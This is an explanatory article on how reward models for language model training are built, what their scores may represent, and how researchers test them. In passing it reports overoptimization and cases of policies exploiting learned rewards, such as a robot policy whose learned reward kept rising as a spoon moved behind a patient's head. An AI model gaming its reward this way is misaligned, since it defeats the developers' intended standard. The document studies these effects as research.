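# What learned reward models in language model training represent

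## How reward models are trained and used, and what their scores might mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on records of which of two responses somebody preferred, so that the preferred response gets the higher score. They then use the score to train or steer a language model. Developers use this method because nobody can write down a rule for a good summary or a tactful reply, but most people can pick the better of two. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of chat assistants have relied on it since about 2022.

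It is less clear what a reward model's score represents than how developers obtain it. A comparison records only which response an annotator chose. The annotator may have chosen it because it was correct, because it merely looked thorough, or because it agreed with their opinions. A model that predicts these choices well may have learned any mixture of these reasons, so it matters which properties of the score training determines and which it does not.

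### From comparisons to a score

Two papers from OpenAI set the pattern. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests and produced InstructGPT. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, which yielded six to 36 comparisons per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

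The reward model begins as a language model. A language model turns text into a hidden state, a long list of numbers computed at each token (a word or piece of a word), and a final layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace the final layer with a scalar head, a single set of weights, random at first, that reduces the hidden state to one number. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives code for the usual design, in which the head reads the hidden state at the last token of the response. The network also produces an output at every earlier token, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) points out that standard training discards those outputs. Training therefore does not constrain the score of a half-finished response.

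The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength and sets the probability that a judge picks the first item at its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score r, then for a prompt x and responses A and B:

> P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

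The function σ is the logistic function, and the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler chooses A. Training minimizes the average, over all comparisons, of the Bradley-Terry loss, in which y⁺ is the response the labeler chose and y⁻ the one the labeler rejected:

> loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The gap is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the model predicts that labelers will choose A 88 percent of the time. The loss on this comparison is 0.13 if the labeler chose A and 2.13 if the labeler chose B, in which case the next training step will narrow the gap. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the gap, the prediction and the loss unchanged.

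A score of 3 means nothing by itself. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change a reward model's predictions about which response people will prefer. For example, the model could add 5 to the score of every response to a cooking prompt and subtract 5 for every response to a law prompt, and its predictions would stay the same. Developers usually set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations.

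### From a score to a policy

In the last stage the score becomes a training signal for the policy, the language model that writes the responses. If developers simply maximized the score, the policy could wander off into text unlike anything in the comparisons. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀, the model as it stood before this stage:

> maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

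The average is over prompts and the policy π's responses to them. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π₀. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. The penalty also limits overoptimization, in which, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed, further gains in the score come with losses on the standard that the score is supposed to track.

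This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to a new use:

> π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to one. To see why the formula holds, call its right-hand side the target. The objective for a given prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the target. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals the target, so this π maximizes the objective.

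The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of its score divided by β, then normalizes. Take two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely, with a score gap of 2. With β at 1, the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring one by e² to 1, or about 7 to 1, which is the same 88 percent as before. With β at 0.5, the odds are about 55 to 1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt again has no effect, because Z(x) cancels it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

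In practice, developers approximate this solution with reinforcement learning, traditionally using an algorithm called PPO. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of those that did better than expected. The expected reward comes from another network, the value function, which estimates at each token the total reward still to come if the current policy continues writing. Both OpenAI teams initialized the value function as a copy of the reward model.

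Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. Solving it for the score gives:

> r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The remaining term, β times the log ratio of policy to reference policy, can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry loss. The developer then trains the language model on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The trained model still defines a score for each response. If training has made a response three times as probable and β is 0.1, its score is 0.1 × log 3, or 0.11. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call a language model used this way an implicit reward model, and one with a scalar head an explicit reward model. The two can share their data, loss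 and starting network, and differ only in how they compute the reward.

A simpler way to use a score leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here, so stretching or squeezing the scale changes nothing. The procedure still amounts to a new policy, and researchers measure how far it has moved by the formula

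> KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from describing each response by its percentile u, between 0 and 1, in the reward model's ranking. One random draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. Its value is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. When N is large, doubling it adds about 0.69.

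For years papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As N grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the N draws will hardly ever contain a repeat. Long free-form text generally meets that condition and one-word answers do not, so a plot that uses the formula for its KL divergence axis can overstate the divergence when answers are short.

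### Kinds of reward model, and their place in 2026

The scalar model with a Bradley-Terry loss is the oldest kind in common use, but the name "reward model" now covers several things.

| Kind | What it scores | What it returns | Usual training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A whole response | One number | Comparisons |
| Generative | One response or a pair, often against a list of criteria | Written reasoning, then scores or a verdict | Prompting alone, or further training on comparisons |
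| Outcome | A whole solution, often at every token | Probability that the final answer is correct | Correct or incorrect final answers |
| Process | Each step of a solution | A score for every step | Labels on the steps |

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the step labels used to train process reward models. Some datasets mark whether a step is correct. Others mark its value, the chance that a solution continuing from there reaches the right answer, which developers estimate by sampling many continuations and counting successes. A valid step that is unlikely to lead to the right answer gets a high label of the first kind and a low label of the second.

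Reinforcement learning no longer relies only on learned scores. Developers prefer to have a program check the result when it can, by comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests. Most requests to an assistant come with neither a known solution nor a test, so developers still use learned reward models for them. Liu and colleagues write that reward models are also used to pick among candidate answers when a model is in service and to filter machine-written training data.

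NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that sends each sample to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. A separate specialist model, trained mainly for conversation, gets its reward from a generative reward model, which compares each response with a fixed one from another company's model and averages scores over a set of criteria. The distinction between verifiers and reward models is not clean even in mathematics, where a language model judges whether another specialist model's answers are right.

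According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models altogether. Rules and test cases handle tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy itself writes judgements using written criteria, and training improves both its judging and its answering.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) supports its move to generative reward models by citing evidence that they generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit. Lambert notes that they have tended to score below existing reward models on benchmarks built for reward models, while the survey by Liu and colleagues finds them ahead in some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same language model. Generative models write out their reasoning, but what their scores mean is still in question because their training target still depends on people's choices. The generative model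 in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them, and its training data include human preferences from a public chatbot arena. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports training on similar data plus newly collected comparisons.

### Four interpretations of the score

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the derivative of x² sin x. Response A is one correct line, "2x sin x + x² cos x". Response B opens warmly, explains the product rule under two headings, works through each part, and gets the sign wrong in the last line. Since only differences between scores are meaningful, the relevant quantity is A's score minus B's.

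On the quality interpretation, the score measures how good the given response is. A is right and B is wrong, so the gap is large and positive. Most users of reward models have this interpretation in mind. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes an overall "goodness" that preference data reveal, but a few lines later it describes a higher score as a higher chance that the raters who supplied the data would prefer the response, which is a different claim.

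Under the forecast interpretation, the score is expected future value. For a finished response, this is the expected value of what follows from it. If students who study B learn the method, spot the slip and pass next week's exam, while those who copy A learn nothing, the gap is somewhat negative. For an unfinished response, the score depends on how the text is likely to end. If B stops just before its last line, everything written so far is correct, but the score would already reflect the risk of a wrong sign. Nikulkov defines this version precisely by saying that the score of a prefix should equal the average final score over the ways the response might continue. He notes that this score depends on which policy writes the continuation and is not the intrinsic quality of the prefix.

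Under the annotator interpretation, the score measures what the people or AI judges who labeled the data would choose. Suppose 88 in 100 of them skim the mathematics and pick B. The gap is then −2, whatever the correct derivative is, while a panel of mathematicians would have produced a positive gap. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure matched the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than human values more broadly. The score also depends on the instructions labelers receive. The same project prioritized helpfulness when labelers made training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

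On the surface interpretation, the score measures features such as length, format or tone that merely accompanied preferred responses. B has more of all three, so the gap is strongly negative, and it would stay the same if someone corrected B's sign. This concern is as old as the method. Stiennon and colleagues' policies learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length removed about a third of the advantage that human feedback gave their larger model over ordinary supervised training. A longer summary can also be better because it covers more, so a score's dependence on length does not show that it tracks only length.

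These readings are compatible with one another. When annotators check carefully and thorough answers are usually correct, all four gaps favor the same response in most pairs, so such preference data alone cannot separate them. A reward model's scores may reflect some of each, in proportions that vary with the type of prompt.

### The base model as a further source

The score also depends on the base model, the pretrained or instruction-tuned language model that developers started from. In an explicit reward model, the head is a list of weights, and the score is the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching entry in the hidden state. The head can therefore use only what is already in the hidden state, which comes from the base model. Training on comparisons adjusts the whole network, but only briefly. Lambert gives a single pass over the data as the usual practice, because more leads to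 overfitting. This training also uses much less data than pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained its latest models on more than 32 trillion tokens, while a widely used public preference dataset holds about 80,000 pairs.

Developers build a reward model from a base model mainly so that it inherits what the base model has learned. Judging whether a response suits a prompt requires understanding both, which no model could learn from 80,000 pairs alone. Nikulkov trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on that dataset from several base models and tested them on held-out pairs. The reward model built on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, picked the preferred response 83.9 percent of the time, and the one built on the largest he used, with 32 billion, did so 93.5 percent of the time. Size was not the only factor, since a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 92.6 percent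 and a Qwen3 model of the same size reached 90.3 percent. The comparisons were identical in every case, so the differences in accuracy came from the base models.

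## What preference data can and cannot settle

Nikulkov's most accurate reward model predicted 93.5 percent of held-out choices, but held-out pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs. If the better answer in that collection is nearly always also the longer one, a model that scores correctness and a model that scores length will be almost equally accurate on both sets.

### Equal accuracy, different scores

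Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a learned reward can predict preferences accurately and still produce a poor policy. In one simulated task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The researchers computed preference labels from a known reward function and trained a network on 52,326 comparisons. The network predicted 97.6 percent of held-out comparisons correctly. A policy optimized against the learned reward fed the patient in 60 percent of attempts, while a policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 percent.

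In most of the training runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The network learned the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. The two agree in front of the face, but a reward based on the signed difference keeps rising as the spoon passes behind the head. The learned reward averaged 277 for the failing policy and 124 for the successful one.

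Language reward models can also have similar accuracy on held-out comparisons and still prefer different responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries. At 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4 percent held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of the same 16 candidate summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Near-ties could account for some of that disagreement but not all of it, because reward models from other seeds scored a model's picks markedly lower than that model did.

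### What comparisons leave open

As the previous section showed, comparisons cannot rule out any shift in the score that depends only on the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that such shifts can make the share of score variation that lies between prompts anything from zero to nearly all of it. They also cause problems when several reward models are combined by taking the median or minimum score, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a loss term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Training on numerical ratings removes the ambiguity because the ratings set a level for each prompt.

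Features that always occur together leave a more serious gap. Suppose a reward model computes its score from two features, each equal to 1 or 0:

> r = a · correct + b · longer

Suppose a reward model adds a to an answer's score for being correct and b for being longer, and that in every training pair the preferred answer is both and the rejected answer is neither. The score gap is then a + b in every pair, and the loss depends only on that sum. Because the labels are unanimous, training keeps increasing the sum, so suppose we stop when it reaches 2. Any split of that 2 between a and b gives the same loss, even if one of them gets all of it, and more pairs of this kind would not change that.

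If we add ten pairs in which the shorter answer is correct and preferred, the gap in each is a − b. With all the weight on "correct", the gap is 2 and the predicted probability of the observed choice is 0.88. With all the weight on "longer", the gap is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The ratio of these probabilities is e², or about 7.4, so the ten pairs together favour "correct" by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

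| Weight on "correct" | Weight on "longer" | Probability of the choice, original pairs | Probability of the choice, new pairs | Odds in favour of "correct" alone after ten new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | (baseline) |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 6 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 290 to 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 485 million to 1 |

Ten pairs give very strong evidence against the idea that the score is length alone, but very little against a score that is one quarter length. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against that mixture would take about 37 pairs. Labelling errors also weaken the evidence. If the annotator had chosen the longer, wrong answer in one of the ten pairs, the odds against pure length would fall from e²⁰ to e¹⁶, about 9 million to 1.

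These ten pairs would barely change the result of an ordinary evaluation. In a dataset of 80,000 pairs, a score based only on length would lose about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy by getting all ten wrong. Training minimizes the average loss over the same 80,000 pairs, so the ten may have little effect on the trained model either. The evidence becomes decisive only when somebody selects or writes such pairs and examines them separately.

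Careful statistics on ordinary pairs can show whether any single score fits annotators' choices. If annotators choose A over B 73 percent of the time, the log odds are about 1. If they also choose B over C 73 percent of the time, a Bradley-Terry score requires them to choose A over C with log odds of about 2, or 88 percent of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact score exists if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Choices generally fail this test when annotators pay more attention to some pairs than to others. Choices shaped by a steady habit of favouring familiar formats or concise answers pass it, even though the habit can reverse the choice that annotators would have made on reflection. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices also cannot identify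 distinct types of annotator behind the data, and that doing so takes rankings of three or more responses.

### Why the size of a gap matters

Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, but the optimized policy also depends on how much higher. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies. A uniform change of scale does little harm because the developer can adjust β to match, but adjusting β cannot correct a change that stretches some reward differences more than others.

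Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to three answers: A is correct and long, B is correct and short, and C is wrong and short. A reward model with weights of 1.9 on "correct" and 0.1 on "longer" scores them 2, 1.9 and 0. Swapping the weights changes the scores to 2, 0.1 and 0. The order is the same, so the two models have the same ranking accuracy and pick the same answers in best-of-N sampling. But they lead to different optimal policies. With the KL penalty coefficient β set to 1, swapping the weights raises the share of long answers from 49 to 78 percent and the share of wrong answers from 7 to 11 percent.

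Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons can reveal the size of the gap between two rewards, as well as their order, if annotators err exactly as the logistic formula assumes and the data are unlimited. An 88 percent majority then implies a gap of 2. Perfectly consistent annotators would reveal only the order. If a dataset has one label per pair, it doesn't show how often annotators would prefer each response, so the estimated gap depends on how the network generalizes from similar pairs.

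The gaps between scores also affect the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. In the paper's experiments, some policies improved more under a learned reward model than under the true reward, because the learned scores were further apart. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds that some scoring errors help, because scoring a mediocre but common response too low can keep the policy from settling on it. So held-out accuracy is an uncertain guide both to what a reward model's score means and to how well the model will train a policy.

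### Two models of what annotators compare

The length example assumed that annotators add up the merits of the text in front of them. They might also consider what might follow from it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal model of each possibility. Both describe choices between segments, which are short stretches of behaviour in which an agent passes through states s, takes actions a and collects a reward r at each step.

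The partial-return model, which most work on RLHF assumes, compares the sums of the rewards inside the segments:

> P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(Σ₁ r − Σ₂ r)

The regret model compares how far the decisions in each segment fell short of the best available ones:

> regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]
>
> P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

V\*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy would still collect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action a first. The difference Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. When every action has a certain outcome, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

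> regret = V\*(start) − (Σ r + V\*(end))

Regret therefore depends on how well the agent can do from where the segment ends, as well as on the rewards within it. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. One segment takes two steps toward the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The segment toward the goal has zero regret, while the other has a regret of 4, because the agent loses 2 during the segment and ends two steps farther from the goal than it started. The regret model therefore predicts that 98 percent of people will choose the segment that approaches the goal.

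To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. In the game, reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that coins and roadblocks could change. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

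The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for the choice a subject made. The regret model's advantage on any one choice is small, but it adds up over 1,812 choices. In a more direct check that held the difference in partial return fixed, subjects still tended to choose the segment that improved the vehicle's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the training set was small, though both models led to near-optimal driving with several hundred preferences.

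The experiment is good evidence that people look ahead when they know the rewards and can see the goal on a map. An annotator reading a chatbot's answer has neither advantage and may forecast wrongly. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, allow for such errors in a third model, the bootstrapped return, which adds the annotator's own estimate of future reward to the partial return. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure but wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. That person will choose a segment that heads left. An algorithm that assumes regret and correct beliefs would infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake. The bootstrapped model can attribute the choice to a mistaken forecast and still recover the goal. A reward model's score can therefore include an inaccurate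 forecast, because the model has learned what annotators expect.

How researchers phrase the question also affects which responses people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training subjects to apply a preference model brought their choices closer to it, and that rewording the question alone sometimes did too. Developers who want annotators to judge only the text, or to judge its likely effects, can therefore partly achieve this by asking them to.

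### When a learned advantage serves as the reward

If annotators choose by regret, training that assumes they choose by partial return learns an approximation of the optimal advantage rather than a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows this and examines what goes wrong when a developer uses the learned function as a reward.

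Using a perfectly learned advantage function as the reward does not change which policies are optimal. In every state, the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less, so the highest total available from any state is 0, and an agent reaches it only by taking a best action every time. Learning also becomes easier, because each action's score already accounts for its long-term effects.

Errors in the learned function do more damage. Comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine its zero point, so the best action in a state may score above or below 0. If some loop of actions has a positive total, an agent that adds up its rewards will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to finish, even when finishing is undesirable. In tests on small grids, this agent and one that takes the highest-scoring action in each state performed differently in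 75 of 1,080 runs. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. Adding training segments that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward, brought the zero point closer to where it should be.

Standard training of chat assistants avoids the problem because it treats each response as a complete task and never adds scores across turns, so the same code works whether the learned function is a reward or an advantage. In slides on the paper, Knox, Stone and colleagues hypothesize that annotators of chatbot responses give regret-based preferences and that engineers have been unknowingly applying the regret model. The grid-world results make this plausible, but they involve no text. A developer who started adding scores over a conversation would need to determine whether the function is a reward or an advantage, since an arbitrary zero point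 could then reward a policy for prolonging the conversation or cutting it short.

### Where quality and forecast coincide

Knox and colleagues note that their two models make identical predictions when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and end in terminal states, after which no more reward can follow. Two finished responses to one prompt meet these conditions if the exchange ends there. Both start from the prompt, and adding a token to a text has only one possible result. V\*(end) is zero for both responses and V\*(start) cancels. The difference in regret then reduces to the difference in partial return, so such comparisons cannot favour one model over the other, however many are collected.

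After reading a response, the user may reply or act on it, and one response may leave the user better placed than the other. The gap between the two scores then combines a difference in the merit of the text and a difference in the value of what follows. Preference comparisons depend only on the sum of these differences, so a score based only on merit and a score based partly on expected consequences can fit the same choices equally well, just as "correct" and "longer" did.

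The same ambiguity applies to how reward is divided within a response. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole trajectories leave the reward open to potential shaping, which moves reward between steps and changes the total by the same amount for every trajectory with the same start. A four-line solution worth 2 could earn 0.5 per line, earn everything on the last line, or earn credit on each line for how much that line improved the chance of a correct ending. Comparisons of finished solutions cannot distinguish these three. Comparisons of fragments remove most of this ambiguity, provided that people judge fragments by partial return (the total reward within the fragment) with logistic noise.

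Separating quality from forecast therefore requires inputs that leave something to predict: unfinished responses, conversations that continue for several turns, or finished responses paired with a record of what happened to the user. As in the delivery experiment, researchers can then hold the quality of the text so far roughly constant and vary its likely outcome.

For each interpretation, the table below gives a pair of inputs on which it disagrees with the other three. "Quality" here means the correctness and completeness of the text as it stands, and the annotators judge only the text they see. If they also forecast, the annotator and forecast interpretations will agree more often. A real score is probably a mixture, so one pair can show which influence is stronger on that input, but estimating the proportions requires measuring the score gap across many pairs.

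| Interpretation | Input A | Input B | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Unfinished solution, terse, every step valid, on a route the policy seldom completes | Unfinished solution, longer and tidier, with a slip that annotators miss and the policy usually repairs | A on quality, B on the other three |
| Forecast of the ending | Unfinished solution, long and tidy, every step valid, on a route the policy seldom completes | Unfinished solution, terse, with an obvious slip that the policy usually repairs | B on forecast, A on the other three |
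| Forecast of consequences | Finished response, a full and polished solution that the student copies without learning | Finished response, a short correct hint from which the student learns the method | B on forecast, A on the other three |
| Annotator | Finished response, true and useful, slightly longer, contradicting a belief that most annotators hold | Finished response, false, slightly shorter, repeating that belief | B on annotator, A on the other three |
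| Surface | Finished response, short, plain and correct, on a question that annotators check carefully | Finished response, long, well formatted and wrong | B on surface, A on the other three |

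## Testing whether the score tracks the quality of the response

The claim that the score tracks quality is easiest to test on questions with checkable answers, because a program or a careful grader can determine which response is right without relying on anyone's preferences.

### Changing the answer, then the prompt

The tester writes two responses that match in length, format and tone, one right and one wrong, and compares their scores. A higher score for the right one is encouraging but not conclusive, since the score may depend on something else in that text. The tester therefore keeps both responses and changes the prompt so that the wrong answer becomes the right one.

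Let response A be "2x sin x + x² cos x" and response B be "2x cos x − x² sin x". A is the derivative of x² sin x, and B is the derivative of x² cos x. Suppose A outscores B by 2 when the prompt asks for the derivative of x² sin x. If only correctness matters, B should lead by 2 when the prompt asks about x² cos x. If only the text of the response matters, A will still lead by 2. Anything in between is a mixture. Writing each gap as A's score minus B's:

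> correctness part = ½ (gap on first prompt − gap on second prompt)
>
> text-only part = ½ (gap on first prompt + gap on second prompt)

If A scores 2 points higher than B on the first prompt and the same as B on the second, each part is 1. The test uses the gap between the two responses' scores because a change in one response's score from one prompt to another means nothing by itself.

The two prompts should be closely related. If the second prompt were about French history, the test would measure only whether the response is on topic. Even a perfect result would not rule out that the score predicts annotators' preferences rather than quality, because annotators who check every derivative would prefer the same responses. Distinguishing these two interpretations requires questions that annotators get wrong.

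### Accuracy when the right answer is known

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, a reward model scores four responses to each prompt. Only one is right, so guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. The sixth subset, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the score gaps among right answers are smaller than the gap between right and wrong answers.

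The table gives results for two scalar reward models from the Skywork family and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

| Subset | Basis of the labels | Skywork V2, 8B | Skywork Gemma v0.2, 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models agree on accuracy | 84.6 | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 37.5 | 61.9 |
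| Math | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 67.2 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Rubrics on when to refuse, then a manual check | 96.7 | 96.9 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 | 91.7 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Manual check | 81.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 |

All these figures are well above chance except the 27B Skywork model's result on precise instructions. It found the response that obeyed the instruction only 37.5 percent of the time, so on such prompts its score is a weak indicator of whether the response did what the user asked. The newer 8B model, the best overall in the paper, reached 66.3 percent. In mathematics, the 8B model picked the right solution out of four options 77.6 percent of the time, which corresponds to between 78 and 93 percent on pairs, since choosing between two is easier. Gemini's lead in mathematics may come from its ability to work through a problem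 before judging, which a scalar model cannot do.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness. They drew 16 responses per prompt from one fixed policy on seven other evaluations, most with checkable answers, and selected the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' average results on these evaluations correlated with their benchmark averages at 0.87. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about correctness, because a score without any would do no better than a random draw. Benchmark accuracy predicted the results of PPO training less well. Reward models with benchmark averages anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some with high averages produced worse ones because they started from a different model than the policy did, such as another fine-tuned version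 of Llama 3.1.

### Surface patterns in the benchmark's own labels

A reward model can also do well on a benchmark because the right responses happen to look different from the wrong ones. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for such differences. A language model read examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The researchers kept the patterns that predicted the labels in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

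In RewardBench 2, the search found 163 patterns in Focus, 61 in Safety and 195 in Ties, but only four in Math and three in Factuality. In Precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidates survived. In Focus, 82 percent of responses longer than 300 words were wrong, compared with about 75 percent of all responses. The odds of being wrong were 6.4 times as high for these longer responses as for the rest, which means that about 58 percent of the shorter ones were right. A scorer could therefore do much better than guessing on Focus by penalizing length, without using the prompt.

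In Safety, 89 percent of responses with apologetic words were correct, and in Math, half of the responses with the phrase "step by step" were correct, against a base rate of about 25 percent. An apology often accompanies a refusal, which is the right response to many Safety prompts, so the Safety pattern partly reflects the quality being tested. The Math pattern is different because using the phrase "step by step" doesn't make a solution correct.

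Ravuru and Srivastava did not run any reward models, so their results show which shortcuts are available, not which ones a model uses. For example, in their own work on text classifiers, one word pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold in the training data, yet they found no reliable sign that either of two classifiers relied on it, though the test had only 27 examples. The Focus pattern also conflicts with the tendency of many reward models to favor longer responses. A model with that tendency would have to overcome it to reach 98.4 percent, which makes the result stronger evidence of quality.

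A tester could find out whether a reward model relies on a surface pattern by computing its accuracy separately on the items where that pattern points to a wrong response. Until someone does, accuracy on the three subsets with few known patterns is the safer measure. The best model scored between 66 and 85 percent on those subsets, compared with 97 and 98 percent on Safety and Focus.

Another weakness of Factuality is that its labels depend on two language models agreeing. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human raters. But no prompted model's verdicts correlated with the human labels above 0.50, while a smaller model trained on such labels reached 0.59. The smaller model may have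 learned the raters' quirks as well as their standards. Still, two language models can agree because they rely on the same features, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checks.

### Replacing a verifier with a reward model

If a reward model's score tracks correctness, it should work as a training reward in place of a program that checks answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with PPO on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. In one run, the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. In the other, it was the score of the 8B Skywork V2 model, which was not given the reference answer. Both runs used the same problems, in the same order, with the same training settings.

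The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and on the 2024 to 2026 exams of AIME, a harder American competition.

| Starting model | MATH500 before | After verifier | After reward model | AIME before | After verifier | After reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 68.4 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 14.9 |
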